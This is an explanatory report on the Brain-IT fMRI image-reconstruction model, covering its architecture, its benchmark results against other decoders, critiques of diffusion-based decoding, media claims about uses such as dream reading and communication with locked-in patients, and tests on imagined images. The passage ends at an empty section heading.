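# Proposed uses of Brain-IT: paralyzed patients, brain injury, imagined images, dreams and EEG

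## How Brain-IT turns a brain scan into a picture

Brain-IT is an artificial intelligence model that uses recordings of people's brain activity to reconstruct photographs they have looked at. Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025) first described the model in *Brain-IT*. They built it in Michal Irani's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. According to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, they presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in April 2026 and publicized it that September. Uses proposed since then include communicating with paralyzed patients and decoding dreams.

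Researchers call a model of this kind a decoder, because it works back from brain activity to what the person saw. An encoder does the reverse and predicts the brain activity that a given picture will cause. Both ideas are older than today's image generators. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the early results. One group used an encoder to identify which of 1,000 candidate pictures a person was viewing, and another trained a decoder on 400 random patterns and could then redraw simple shapes and letters on a ten-by-ten grid. Around 2023, several groups produced realistic pictures by attaching diffusion models to their decoders. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from visual noise and removing it step by step. Features decoded from the brain steer that process toward the picture the person saw.

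### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly. Active neurons use oxygen, the body sends them more oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) describes the raw recording as a time sequence of three-dimensional images of the brain. Each image divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, which measure 1.8 millimeters on a side in the recordings behind Brain-IT. That is fine-grained for fMRI, but each voxel still contains many thousands of neurons, and the scanner measures only their combined effect on the blood.

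Blood oxygen also responds slowly. After a brief flash of light, it peaks in the visual part of the brain about five seconds later and takes another ten seconds or so to settle. A faster scanner does not remove this delay, because it arises in the blood vessels. Brain-IT's training data came from people who saw each photograph for three seconds and the next one shortly after, so the response to one picture was still building when another appeared. Researchers separate the overlapping responses with a statistical model that uses each picture's onset time to estimate how strongly each voxel responded to it.

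The result is a single number per voxel per picture. In *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains*, which describes the encoder Brain-IT relies on, Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues (2024) state two assumptions behind that number: earlier pictures don't affect the response to the current one, and the same picture always evokes the same response. They acknowledge that the second assumption ignores how a brain's responses drift over time.

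For each picture, Brain-IT's input is a list of about 40,000 numbers with no time axis. Computing the list requires knowing when the picture appeared.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a public collection in which eight people viewed photographs inside a scanner with a magnetic field of 7 tesla (most hospital scanners use 1.5 or 3). The photographs come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which people have labeled the objects. Each volunteer's set had about 9,000 pictures unique to them and another 1,000 shared by all eight.

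*BrainJanus* (2026), which introduces another model trained on NSD, describes the experiment's procedure. Each picture appeared three times, and after each showing the volunteer reported whether it had appeared before. Four of the eight volunteers (subjects 1, 2, 5 and 7) completed every session, which took about 40 hours of scanning per person. Research groups usually train their models on the pictures that only one volunteer saw and test them on the pictures shown to all eight, and Brain-IT uses the same split.

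### From 40,000 voxels to a picture

Brain-IT first assigns each of the roughly 40,000 voxels, most of them in visual areas, to one of 128 clusters, which are the same for every person. Voxels that respond to similar picture features go in the same cluster, wherever they are in the brain. Brain-IT identifies these voxels by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of 256 numbers summarizing the picture features that drive each voxel. The encoder learns these embeddings during its own training.

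To get an idea of what such clusters contain, Beliy and colleagues grouped the voxels of two NSD volunteers by their encoder embeddings. Some groups responded most to food, faces, text or outdoor scenes, although the two volunteers had viewed different training photographs. Matching groups lay in nearby parts of the two brains, but more than half of the voxel positions in each group differed between the two people, even after anatomical alignment.

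Next the model condenses each cluster into one token, a list of 512 numbers. Write v_i for the response of voxel i and e_i for a second embedding, 512 numbers long, which the decoder learns for its own purposes. Leaving out some learned rescaling, the token for cluster k is

t_k = Σ α_ki · (v_i e_i)

where the sum runs over the voxels in the cluster. The weights α_ki come from an attention mechanism, a standard component of modern AI models. It compares each term v_i e_i with a learned profile of the cluster and gives the closer matches more weight. At this point 40,000 separate responses have become 128 tokens, and nothing after this point depends on how many voxels a particular brain contributed.

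A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then converts the 128 tokens into a description of the picture. It lets the tokens exchange information and has a set of queries, each corresponding to one feature at one place in the image. Each query draws on whichever clusters help predict its patch of the image. Beliy and colleagues stress this direct link from clusters to places in the image.

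Brain-IT uses two versions of the transformer, one trained for structure and one for meaning. The structural version predicts features from VGG, an existing object-recognition network whose early layers respond to edges, colors and textures. Brain-IT then adjusts an untrained image network over 2,000 rounds until the image it produces, run through VGG, yields features close to the predicted ones. The result is a coarse picture of 112 by 112 pixels, with blobs of roughly the right color in roughly the right places.

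The semantic version predicts features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, so the features capture what a picture is about. They guide the diffusion model. Diffusion usually starts from pure noise, but Brain-IT enlarges the coarse picture, adds a moderate amount of noise and starts at the noise level of step 14 of 38. This keeps enough of the layout for the model to fill in content without moving everything around.

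Finally, a second diffusion model smooths textures and repairs faces. In the developers' example, it corrects a cat's eyes. Such detail comes from what the generator has learned about cats. When the two branches produce conflicting results, or one decodes the scan incorrectly, the picture can have the right subject in the wrong layout or the wrong subject in the right layout. The developers show examples of both.

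Brain-IT's design centers on shared functional clusters, but the developers' comparisons suggest that these clusters contribute only modestly to its accuracy. Grouping voxels by anatomical position instead lowered the CLIP score, one of the main accuracy measures explained below, from 96.4% to 95.6%. Using 8 clusters instead of 128 had the same effect.

### The encoder as a source of extra training data

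NSD contains about 73,000 pairs of picture and scan, which is a lot of scanning but very little data for training an image model. The encoder extends this data by predicting how strongly any voxel would respond to any picture, given the voxel's embedding. It takes about 50 milliseconds per picture. It starts from the features of DINOv2, an image network trained on far more pictures than any scanner study could use. One attention step selects which places in the picture matter for the voxel, and another selects which kinds of feature matter.

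Brain-IT's training data combined real scans with scans the encoder predicted for about 120,000 unlabeled COCO photographs that none of the real training scans covered. Adding the predicted scans improved results moderately. The CLIP score rose from 95.2% to 96.4%, and the pixel-by-pixel correlation between reconstruction and original rose from 0.365 to 0.386, but one structural measure fell slightly. A later retest of the model suggests that the extra photographs may matter more for unfamiliar subjects than these averages show.

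### Calibration to a new person

Different people's brains respond differently to the same picture, so researchers must fit a trained decoder to each new person, using scans recorded while that person looks at known pictures. Most earlier decoders needed many hours of these scans, and Brain-IT's clearest practical advance is that it needs fewer.

First, the developers adapt the encoder to the new person by fitting only that person's voxel embeddings. These embeddings show which cluster each voxel belongs to and serve as the decoder's starting point. Then the developers repeat the decoder's training on the person's real scans and on synthetic scans from the adapted encoder, again changing only the voxel embeddings. The clusters' learned profiles, the transformer and the diffusion model stay frozen.

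Adapting the model to a new brain means learning only the voxel embeddings, but these still contain about 20 million values, 512 for each of 40,000 voxels. An hour of scanning can be enough to learn them because the rest of the model is frozen, so useful embeddings have to fit patterns it has already learned from other brains.

The encoder has passed a harder version of this test than the decoder has. Beliy and colleagues trained it on 7-tesla NSD recordings, then adapted it to people from two older studies that used 3-tesla and 4-tesla scanners and different kinds of pictures. It predicted those people's responses better than encoders trained on their data alone, although the advantage on the 4-tesla data was not statistically significant with just 100 examples. The Brain-IT paper reports no such transfer for picture reconstruction.

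A short calibration also covers some kinds of objects poorly. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, counted the objects in a random set of 225 NSD pictures, roughly the number shown in a one-hour session. On average, 31.5 of COCO's 80 object categories appeared in five pictures or fewer. For those objects, the model has almost no data from the new person and must rely on other people's brain scans or on synthetic ones.

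### The test and the scores

Beliy and colleagues compared Brain-IT with several earlier decoders on the shared NSD pictures, averaging the results across the four people with complete recordings. MindEye2 and MindTuner are the most useful comparisons because they also had published results for a new person with one hour of data.

| Training data from the tested person | Model | Pixel correlation | Structural similarity | Two-way identification (Inception) | Two-way identification (CLIP) |
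|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | MindEye2 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 95.4% | 93.0% |
| 40 hours | MindTuner | 0.322 | 0.421 | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| 40 hours | Brain-IT | 0.386 | 0.486 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| 1 hour | MindEye2 | 0.195 | 0.419 | 81.2% | 79.2% |
| 1 hour | MindTuner | 0.224 | 0.420 | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| 1 hour | Brain-IT | 0.331 | 0.473 | 94.4% | 93.0% |

Pixel correlation and structural similarity compare the reconstruction directly with the original, and a perfect copy scores 1 on both. Two-way identification is an easier test. An image-recognition network (Inception or CLIP in the table) compares the reconstruction with the original and with one other picture, and the score is the percentage of comparisons in which the original is the closer match. Guessing would score 50%. A score of 96.4% means that the original was the closer match about 96 times in 100, not that the reconstruction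 is 96% accurate.

Brain-IT's lead over earlier methods is solid but not dramatic with 40 hours of scan data, and large with one hour. Its developers' claim that it needs only one hour of data to match earlier methods trained on 40 mostly holds. With one hour, Brain-IT equals 40-hour MindEye2 on CLIP identification and is slightly ahead on pixel correlation, but it is slightly behind on Inception and two measures of semantic distance.

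Part of Brain-IT's lead over MindEye2 may come from its input. Kim and colleagues note that MindEye2 uses about 15,000 voxels and Brain-IT about 40,000, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new architecture. When they trained Brain-IT without its synthetic data, their scores were close to the ones its developers reported for that version, which is some evidence that the results are reproducible.

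The developers report that even 15 minutes of data from one person, subject 1, gave usable pictures, with a CLIP score of 91.3%. The 15-minute figure may be too low, because they equate it with 450 scans, and showing 450 pictures for three seconds each would take more than 22 minutes.

Two-way scores cluster near the maximum, which Beliy and colleagues warn makes the problem look closer to solved than it is. They also ran a much harder version of the test, in which CLIP had to match each of subject 1's reconstructions to the right picture among 1,000. Brain-IT succeeded 39.3% of the time and MindEye2 23.8%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Brain-IT's reconstructions therefore carry a good deal of information about the particular picture, although another picture matched better about 60% of the time.

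### What the test leaves open

The "new" person in these experiments was new only in a narrow sense, because he or she came from the same dataset as the people the model had learned from, lay in the same 7-tesla scanner and looked at photographs from the same collection, and the scans were preprocessed in the same way. All four test subjects had also finished about 40 hours of scanning, which selects for people who lie still and pay attention. Signal quality varies even among NSD's volunteers. The encoder predicted 99% of the voxels in subject 1 better than chance and 93% in subject 8, who was not among the four. Everyone tested was looking at a picture, so the scores don't measure how well Brain-IT works on imagined pictures, which need separate tests.

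The Brain-IT paper does not say, in the main text or the appendix, whether its developers averaged the fMRI responses to each test picture. A single response is noisy, but each test picture was shown three times, so researchers can average the three responses to get a cleaner one. Beliy and colleagues call this general practice in the field, and *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2026), a report on another decoder tested on NSD, states that its developers did it. Kim and colleagues report that Brain-IT takes single-showing responses as input, but one can average such responses before feeding them in. If the published scores do rest on three showings, a reconstruction from one showing would be worse by some unknown amount, which matters because many of the proposed uses involve a moment that happens only once.

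The published tests also ran offline, on recordings that other researchers had made years earlier. Shirakawa and colleagues point out that most reconstruction research works this way, while people discussing it in public tend to assume that brain data are easy to obtain in real time.

### Can the generator make it up?

Diffusion models produce convincing pictures even when the brain data contain little information. Shirakawa and colleagues based a detailed critique on this point, examining two decoders from 2023, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, that had given impressive results on NSD.

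The decoders were first tested on a different dataset, Deeprecon, whose test and training pictures show separate categories of objects. The quality of the reconstructions dropped sharply. From scans of people viewing plain geometric shapes, the decoders produced realistic scenes that had little to do with the shapes. An older method, which uses VGG features and no diffusion model, gave faithful but less polished results on both datasets.

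Then they shuffled each voxel's responses separately across the test pictures, which destroys any link between a scan and the picture the person saw. They fed the shuffled data to StableDiffusionReconstruction, followed its developers' published procedure of generating five images and keeping the one most similar to the original, and still got plausible matches. The developers of Brain-Diffuser had not selected their images this way, so this particular finding does not apply to their results.

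NSD makes such successes easier. Shirakawa and colleagues mapped its pictures by the meaning of their captions and found about 40 clusters, most of which a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe. The test pictures fell into the same clusters as the training pictures and often closely resembled some of them in both subject and layout. A decoder can therefore do well by recognizing a familiar category and letting the generator draw a typical example. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, describes the limiting case, in which the output depends less on the brain signal and becomes more like the generator's standard picture for the guessed category, while looking just as polished.

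There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Many decoders use linear regression to get from voxels to image features, and Shirakawa and colleagues show that the features such a model predicts are always a weighted sum of the features it saw in training:

ŷ = Σ m_i y_i

Here y_i is the feature list of training picture i, and the brain scan sets only the weights m_i. If the training pictures fall into a few clusters, every prediction stays in the space those clusters span. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse." The equation does not apply to a transformer such as Brain-IT's, but they argue that flexible models could have the same problem, perhaps in a more severe form.

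Two-way identification is a poor instrument for detecting it. Suppose the test pictures fall into k equally large categories, and a decoder tells categories apart with accuracy q but is reduced to guessing within a category. Shirakawa and colleagues derive its expected score:

accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

With q = 1, the score is 75% for two categories and 98.75% for 40, which is about the number found in NSD. A decoder that gets only the category right could therefore score higher than Brain-IT's 96.4%.

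*Phantom Evidence*, a 2026 paper on false positives that generative AI produces in science, proposes a stricter test for reconstructions. It argues that real reconstructions can be told from spurious ones by identification among many candidates, but not by realism, because the diffusion model guarantees realism. Brain-IT identified the right picture among 1,000 candidates 39.3% of the time, and MindEye2 did so 23.8% of the time. If the candidates were split into 40 equal categories of 25 pictures, a decoder that knew only the category would be right about 4% of the time. Category guessing alone therefore cannot account for either model's results.

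The structural branch gives more direct evidence. It produces its coarse pictures before any diffusion model is involved, and these reach a pixel correlation of 0.438, higher than the 0.386 of the finished reconstructions, so layout and color come from the scan. The diffusion model loses some of that fidelity but makes the content more recognizable, raising CLIP identification from 85.8% for the coarse pictures to 96.4% for the finished ones. The branch also relies on VGG features, the family that did best in the critique by Shirakawa and colleagues. The critique tested whether features predicted from a scan resembled those of the true test picture more than those of any of 8,859 training pictures. Predicted CLIP features almost never did, while predicted VGG features did at a moderate rate.

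The look-alikes remain a problem, because a decoder could pass every test so far by recovering both layout and subject from a near-duplicate in its training set. The developers tested Brain-IT only on NSD and reported no run on scrambled scans. The best evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who removed a whole class of object, such as animals or vehicles, from one person's training data and tested the decoder on pictures containing it. They did this for twelve classes and four people. As well as using identification scores, they ran an object detector over the reconstructions and counted how often it found the right object.

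| Share of objects recovered | Class included in training | Class removed | Class removed, synthetic scans added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% |

The older decoders largely lost the ability to show an object once it was missing from the person's training data. MindEye2 still scored 83.5% on CLIP identification in this test, so that measure is poor at detecting this failure. Brain-IT kept nearly two thirds of its recall and lost even less on layout, with pixel correlation falling only from 0.337 to 0.321. The criticism therefore applies less strongly to Brain-IT, which can show objects that were missing from the person's training data, though a substantial part of its usual performance depends on having seen them in training.

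Kim and colleagues left out Brain-IT's own synthetic data to compare the three decoders fairly. The full model trains on synthetic scans for 120,000 varied photographs, so its results would probably be closer to those in the right-hand column. However, Brain-IT could still learn about the missing class from the other volunteers' recordings. A class of object absent from everyone's data would be a harder case.

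In the left-hand column, which covers the best conditions (the class was in the training data, and the person looked straight at the photograph in a 7-tesla scanner), Brain-IT reproduced the right object about half the time. The measure is strict because it gives small and rare objects as much weight as common ones and counts a giraffe in place of a zebra as a miss. Counting any object of the right class as a hit raises the figure to 67.2%. The pictures look equally convincing when the object is wrong, so a viewer without the original can't tell which pictures are wrong.

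## Who proposed these uses, and in what words

Most of the uses proposed for Brain-IT in the autumn of 2026 predate the model. Irani's lab had named several of them in its papers and in the description of a research grant. Journalists repeated these, often with less hedging, and added others without saying who had suggested them.

### Before the publicity

A 2019 paper from the lab, on an earlier method of reconstructing pictures from fMRI, already mentioned dreams and mental imagery (picturing something not in view). Beliy and colleagues cite disorders of consciousness, which include coma and the vegetative state, in the introduction to the Brain-IT paper.

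The lab set out its hopes most fully in the description of MindReading, a project funded by the European Research Council. CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, lists the project under a 2023 call for proposals. Half of the project concerns whether researchers can recover a neural network's training data from its parameters. The other half concerns whether they can decode what a person "saw/heard/thinks" from brain activity. The applicants expect progress on each question to help with the other.

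The applicants say possible benefits include exploring dreams and communicating with locked-in patients, who are almost completely paralyzed but fully aware. Many of these patients can still move their eyes, but those with the complete form of the syndrome cannot. The list of expected outcomes is worded more firmly and includes "Allow 'locked-in' (ALS) patients to communicate their thoughts/needs." ALS, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement. The applicants call their goals ambitious but "within reach," citing initial explorations, and add that the intermediate goals are worthwhile on their own.

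The plan involves no patients. The applicants write that they need neither human subjects nor expertise in brain science, only public datasets and methods from computer vision and deep learning. They also see no risk to privacy, because decoding requires the person's cooperation. Brain-IT's results on NSD show that public data are enough to build and compare decoders. But showing that a paralyzed person can communicate through a decoder would require data from such patients, which another group would have to record and publish.

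The lab was also using the phrase "reading minds" before the 2026 coverage. In *Reading Minds & Machines*, a June 2024 talk for the Weizmann Institute's Department of Brain Sciences, Irani (2024) asked whether images a person saw can be reconstructed from fMRI recordings, and answered "Yes!" That claim covered only pictures people had looked at, which is narrower than the title suggests.

### The statements of September and October 2026

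The Weizmann Institute issued a press release on Brain-IT, *The new science of mind reading*, on September 14, 2026. Two days later, Jeffay (2026) covered the model for the Jewish Chronicle in *AI system that can 'read your mind' developed in Israel* and quoted Irani on its advantages over earlier decoders. *New breakthrough in AI "mind reading"* (Cailianshe, 2026), a Chinese newswire report from October 10, contains the same quotations and a statement by Irani about video and dreams. That statement probably comes from the release as well.

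MIT Technology Review published an article on October 1 that several later reports drew on. Mark (2026), in *The computer that can read your mind*, reposted the article's opening paragraphs on a blog. Corky (2026), in *An AI 'Mind-Reading' Tool*, posted its headline and subheading on the link-sharing site Drudge Retort. Two Russian-language reports followed. NEWSru.co.il published *AI model developed by Israeli scientists recognizes from fMRI what a person sees* (2026) in Israel on October 4. Gubailovsky's *AI model recognizes from MRI what a person sees and may learn to visualize dreams* appeared on the Russian site TechInsider the next day.

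The earliest traceable statements linking each use to Brain-IT are as follows, with the Russian and Chinese wording paraphrased in English:

| Use | Who said it | Date in 2026 | Wording | Stated caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating with locked-in people | Irani's hope, as reported by MIT Technology Review | October 1 | "could perhaps be used to help locked-in people communicate" | "perhaps" |
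| Communicating with fully paralyzed people | NEWSru.co.il, naming no source | October 4 | The model may give them a voice | None |
| Assessing patients with severe brain injuries | Jeffay, naming no source | September 16 | "could eventually help doctors assess awareness" | "eventually" |
| Studying imagination | Jeffay, naming no source | September 16 | May one day help researchers study what happens when people imagine | Not shown to reconstruct "arbitrary thoughts" |
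| Reconstructing imagined pictures | Unnamed "scientists," in MIT Technology Review's subheading | October 1 | "inner thoughts, mental images, or even dreams" | They "hope" it could |
| Reading dreams | Irani, in the statement quoted by Cailianshe | Probably September 14 | It may be possible in the future | Only if researchers overcome several obstacles |
| Portable EEG, as a danger | NEWSru.co.il, in a passage on neuroethicists' concerns | October 4 | Others could extract personal data and thoughts without permission | Only if someone adapts the technology to EEG headsets |
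| Portable EEG, as a product | Gubailovsky, naming no source | October 5 | "Mind reading" would reach consumer devices | Only if AI decodes EEG as accurately as fMRI |

Irani's remarks are guarded. In the paragraphs that Mark reposted, she hopes first that the tool will reveal more about how the brain works, and then mentions locked-in people and dreams with a "perhaps." On dreams, she names obstacles, including the slowness of fMRI, before she mentions any prospect of success. The subheading of the same MIT Technology Review article is less guarded, adding "inner thoughts" to the list and attributing the hope to scientists in general.

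News reports soon dropped the hedging. By October 4, NEWSru.co.il was reporting that the developers planned to reconstruct video, sound, dreams and imagined pictures. Three days later, *«Sehr beeindruckend»: KI rekonstruiert Bilder direkt aus dem Gehirn* (Diemer, 2026), a German-language report, was published with a summary stating that the developers want to use the model to make dreams visible. According to Cailianshe, the lab is working on sound and ultimately wants to decode video, so those two plans are real. Dreams are a more distant hope that depends on solving video first.

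The phrase "fully paralyzed" first appears in the NEWSru.co.il report, a summary of MIT Technology Review's article, and may just be a loose rendering of "locked-in." The terms are not equivalent, because a locked-in person who can still move their eyes can already use them to answer questions, while a fully paralyzed person cannot.

The proposal to use Brain-IT to assess brain injuries is harder to trace. Jeffay suggested it without attributing it to anyone, and extended it to patients who cannot speak or move after a stroke. He may have taken the idea from the release or from the paper's mention of disorders of consciousness. The closest to an outside endorsement came from Judy Illes, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia who did not work on the model. She told MIT Technology Review that the idea of using the approach therapeutically for people with neurologic conditions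 was "tremendously exciting." She did not name a condition or treatment in the passage that Mark reposted. Cailianshe later reported that some neuroscientists saw promise in the model for treating neurological patients, a claim that may be based on this one remark.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Irani does not mention it in any of the remarks quoted in these reports. NEWSru.co.il raised it as a threat to privacy, and a day later Gubailovsky presented it as the way to avoid the bulk of MRI scanners. He added that neuroscientists were already adapting the algorithms to EEG, but did not name any. Some groups do reconstruct images from EEG, and the hopes for their work are similar. In May 2026, Nautilus (2026) reported that physics students at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey had trained models on EEG recordings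 to tell when a person was looking at a pizza, a panda or another kind of object. The magazine introduced this result by imagining a machine that reads dreams and gives shape to the thoughts of a patient in a coma.

Cailianshe also cited a proposal about brain decoding in general, made three years before the Brain-IT paper. In 2022 the Princeton neuroscientist Kenneth Norman suggested that this kind of technology might help people with depression or anxiety. A therapist could use feedback from a brain scan to show patients when their thinking had fallen into a negative loop, and then help them get out of it.

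### Errors in the coverage

The most common error was to confuse seeing with thinking. In *New AI Can Figure Out What You're Thinking About*, a report for Futurism, Landymore (2026) invited readers to close their eyes and let the AI search their gray matter, but the volunteers had their eyes open and were looking at photographs. Landymore first wrote that the tool predicts what a person is looking at and then recreates what the person is "picturing," treating the two as the same. Later in the report, he correctly explained that the scans came from people who were shown thousands of images.

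Other outlets made the same mistake in their headlines. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) used an English page title about reconstructing "Images from Thoughts." A day later, the Hungarian site PCWPlus ran a headline about an AI that reconstructs our memories, although the summary directly below it correctly refers to pictures people are looking at. Anyone who read only these headlines would conclude that Brain-IT can already decode imagined pictures, which is one of the uses not yet tested.

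The lab is partly responsible for the description of Brain-IT as mind reading. The Weizmann Institute called it a "mind-reading" model, and NEWSru.co.il quotes Irani as saying that mind reading is a good name for what her team does. But the institute put the term in quotation marks and immediately specified that the model works from the brain activity of a person viewing a scene.

Jeffay made a less obvious error about who ran the experiment. He wrote that the Weizmann team showed people pictures of a surfer, a giraffe and other subjects inside an MRI scanner, then asked the AI to work out what they had seen. The team scanned nobody for the published tests, which used the existing NSD recordings. Jeffay's version makes Brain-IT sound like a working system that a hospital could try on a patient. Landymore correctly described the scans as a public dataset, but he overstated their resolution,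 writing that they could show a cubic millimeter of brain tissue. NSD's voxels have nearly six times that volume.

Irani herself overstated her model's advantage. Jeffay and Cailianshe both quote her as saying that other models need dozens of hours of scans to adapt to a new person, while hers needs one. MindEye2 and MindTuner can also work from one hour of data, but her model is much more accurate than they are with that amount.

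Blizovsky (2026) gave the most careful account of the model, in an October 11 article for the Israeli science site Hayadan. He wrote that the experiments involved pictures people saw during a scan and do not show that it can read free thoughts, intentions or dreams. He added that the one-hour figure covers only calibration to a new person, not training the whole system. Live Science's November coverage also described only pictures that people had "looked at," and MIT Technology Review's headline mentioned only reconstructing "what you're looking at."

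### Plans for patients

Blizovsky added that the results are not a clinical test in a broad population. He, Cailianshe and NEWSru.co.il discuss future uses without naming a patient study, a clinical partner or a trial. This is only weak evidence that none is under way, since a hospital can prepare a study for months before journalists hear of it.

The MindReading grant gives a better idea of what the lab intended. The lab planned to work from public recordings, as it did in the published Brain-IT experiments. Testing the model on patients would go beyond that plan, and the lab would need a partner with a suitable scanner, access to patients and the clinical expertise to judge whether they could take part.

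## Reconstructing images that a person imagines

Decoding imagined pictures seems to be the smallest step beyond what Brain-IT already does, because the scanner and the model could stay the same and the person would simply no longer be looking at a photograph. Researchers have tested several earlier decoders on scans of the same volunteers whose data trained Brain-IT, recorded while they imagined pictures. Most of the decoders that worked on viewed pictures kept a good part of their accuracy on imagined ones, but MindEye2, whose image generator Brain-IT later adopted, lost most of it.

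### How imagining differs from seeing

When a person looks at a cup, signals from the eyes first reach the early visual cortex, where each small patch of tissue responds to edges and colors at one place in the scene. Higher visual areas then respond to whole objects. When a person imagines a cup, signals travel largely in the opposite direction. According to *Seeing Without Seeing*, frontal, parietal and higher visual areas generate the mental image and send signals back to the early visual areas. The resulting activity overlaps with the activity that viewing produces, so a decoder trained on viewing can use some of it. The overlap is strong for what a picture shows but weak for where its details are.

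Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues (2025) list further differences in *NSD-Imagery*. The signal during imagery is much weaker relative to the noise, and it varies in fewer independent ways from one picture to the next. It is also spatially coarser. They cite a 2020 study by Breedlove and colleagues, in which voxels in early visual cortex responded to larger areas of the scene, and to coarser patterns, during imagery than during viewing. A voxel that responds to a thin edge at one spot during viewing may therefore respond to a broad region during imagery, but a decoder trained on viewing would still treat its activity as evidence of a thin edge at that spot. Breedlove and colleagues concluded that seen and imagined pictures have distinct codes in the brain, and attributed the difference to feedback from higher areas.

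It matters a good deal whether the code really differs or the signal is just weaker. In simplified form, *Seeing Without Seeing* writes the brain's response as

x = a · f(s) + noise

where s is the picture, f(s) is the pattern of activity that represents it and a is the strength of the signal. If imagery only lowers a, averaging many repetitions and rescaling the result would go a long way toward fixing the problem. If f itself changes, a cleaner recording won't help much, and someone would have to retrain the decoder on imagery or learn how to translate between the two codes.

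How well classifiers transfer between viewing and imagery seems to depend on the part of the brain. *Seeing Without Seeing* describes a 2010 experiment in which Reddy and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four categories of object, so chance was 25%. Classifiers trained and tested on imagery scored 50%. Those trained on one state and tested on the other scored 47% and 52%, so the transfer lost almost no accuracy at the level of categories. In early visual areas, however, only classifiers trained and tested on viewing beat chance. Those areas do carry some information during imagery. In 2015, Naselaris and colleagues used them to pick out the artwork a person was recalling, one of five they had memorized, from among random photographs.

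People with aphantasia, who have never been able to form mental images at will, provide some evidence that the code changes between viewing and imagining. In a 2025 study that the review describes, Chang and colleagues could use activity in the primary visual cortex to decode what these people were trying to imagine, as they could in other people, but the patterns did not match those from viewing. Decoding between viewing and imagining was 43.9% accurate in the comparison group and 26.2% accurate in people with aphantasia, which was no better than chance. A weaker copy of the viewing code would not easily produce that result. A decoder like Brain-IT, which has learned only from viewing, could therefore fail in such a person even though the scan contains the information.

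Brain activity can be decodable even when the person experiences no mental image. Horikawa (2025), in *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, notes that it remains unclear how much the features shared by imagery and perception contribute to awareness. Among people who have mental images, more vivid imagery goes with brain activity that more closely matches activity during viewing, so reconstruction accuracy probably varies a lot from person to person.

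### The NSD-Imagery test

The main test of whether decoders transfer comes from the eight NSD volunteers, who returned for one more session in the same 7-tesla scanner. Before that session, they memorized 18 items, each paired with a letter. Six were simple shapes (four bars at different angles and two crosses), six were complex pictures (five NSD photographs and a painting) and six were single words such as "banana," "mammal" and "stripes."

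In the viewing runs, a volunteer saw a picture with its letter for three seconds. In the imagery runs, the volunteer saw only the letter and an empty frame, had three seconds to imagine the matching item inside the frame, then pressed a button to report whether the image was vivid. Volunteers saw each picture eight times and imagined each item 16 times. The viewing runs came first, in separate blocks, so leftover blood-oxygen responses to a picture could not be mistaken for imagery.

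Kneeland and colleagues took five decoders trained on 40 hours of NSD viewing data per person and ran them, without any training on imagery, on the new scans of the four volunteers who had completed NSD. Five hundred people recruited online scored the results by picking which of two reconstructions was closer to a target. Both reconstructions came from the same decoder and volunteer, but one was of a different item of the same type. Because the generator made both equally realistic, raters could not succeed by choosing the more realistic picture.

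A year later, in *MIRAGE*, much of the same group (Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) published a decoder designed for imagined images and tested it in the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would score 50%.

| Decoder | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Complex pictures, seen | Complex pictures, imagined | Words, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
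| MIRAGE | 80.8 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 83.2 | 77.7 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8 | 68.2 | 88.5 | 82.7 | 71.0 |
| MindEye1 | 79.3 | 71.0 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 65.7 |
| iCNN | 75.9 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| MindEye2 | 75.5 | 50.2 | 90.6 | 64.8 | 55.7 |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.0 | 57.3 | 50.2 | 48.3 | 53.1 |

MindEye2 had the best score on complex pictures that people viewed, but one of the worst when they imagined the same pictures. It scored at chance on imagined shapes. Kneeland and colleagues conclude that accuracy on imagined images is "largely decoupled" from accuracy on viewed ones.

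That conclusion depends heavily on MindEye2. Without it, the decoders that did well on seen pictures also did well on imagined ones, and Takagi and Nishimoto's method failed at both. A fairer reading is that a decoder has to work on seen pictures to have any chance with imagined ones, but that good scores on seen pictures don't guarantee success. Individual pictures that a decoder reconstructed well from viewing also tended to come out better from imagery, though the link was weak, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.22 depending on the decoder.

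The scores of 82% and 83% on complex pictures are impressive, but the test is easy in several ways. The decoders worked from averages of repeated attempts. The pictures included donuts, a surfer and a bird, so a decoder that recovered only "food" or "water sports" could often win the comparison. The volunteers were also recalling pictures they had memorized, most of them NSD photographs they had already viewed repeatedly. *Seeing Without Seeing* reports that every imagery reconstruction it found that had been scored against an image relied on memorized pictures. The six words come closer to free imagination, but there is no record of what each volunteer pictured for a word like "banana", so the reconstructions can't be checked against an image.

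Reconstructions of imagined pictures lose more of the layout than of the subject matter. MIRAGE's pixel correlation fell by about half, from 0.221 for seen pictures to 0.104 for imagined ones, while its margin over chance with human raters shrank by only about a sixth. However, the automated measures are erratic on so few pictures. For example, the decoder iCNN scored 15.5% on CLIP identification for imagined complex pictures, far below chance, although raters matched its reconstructions correctly 70% of the time.

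### Which designs carry over to imagery

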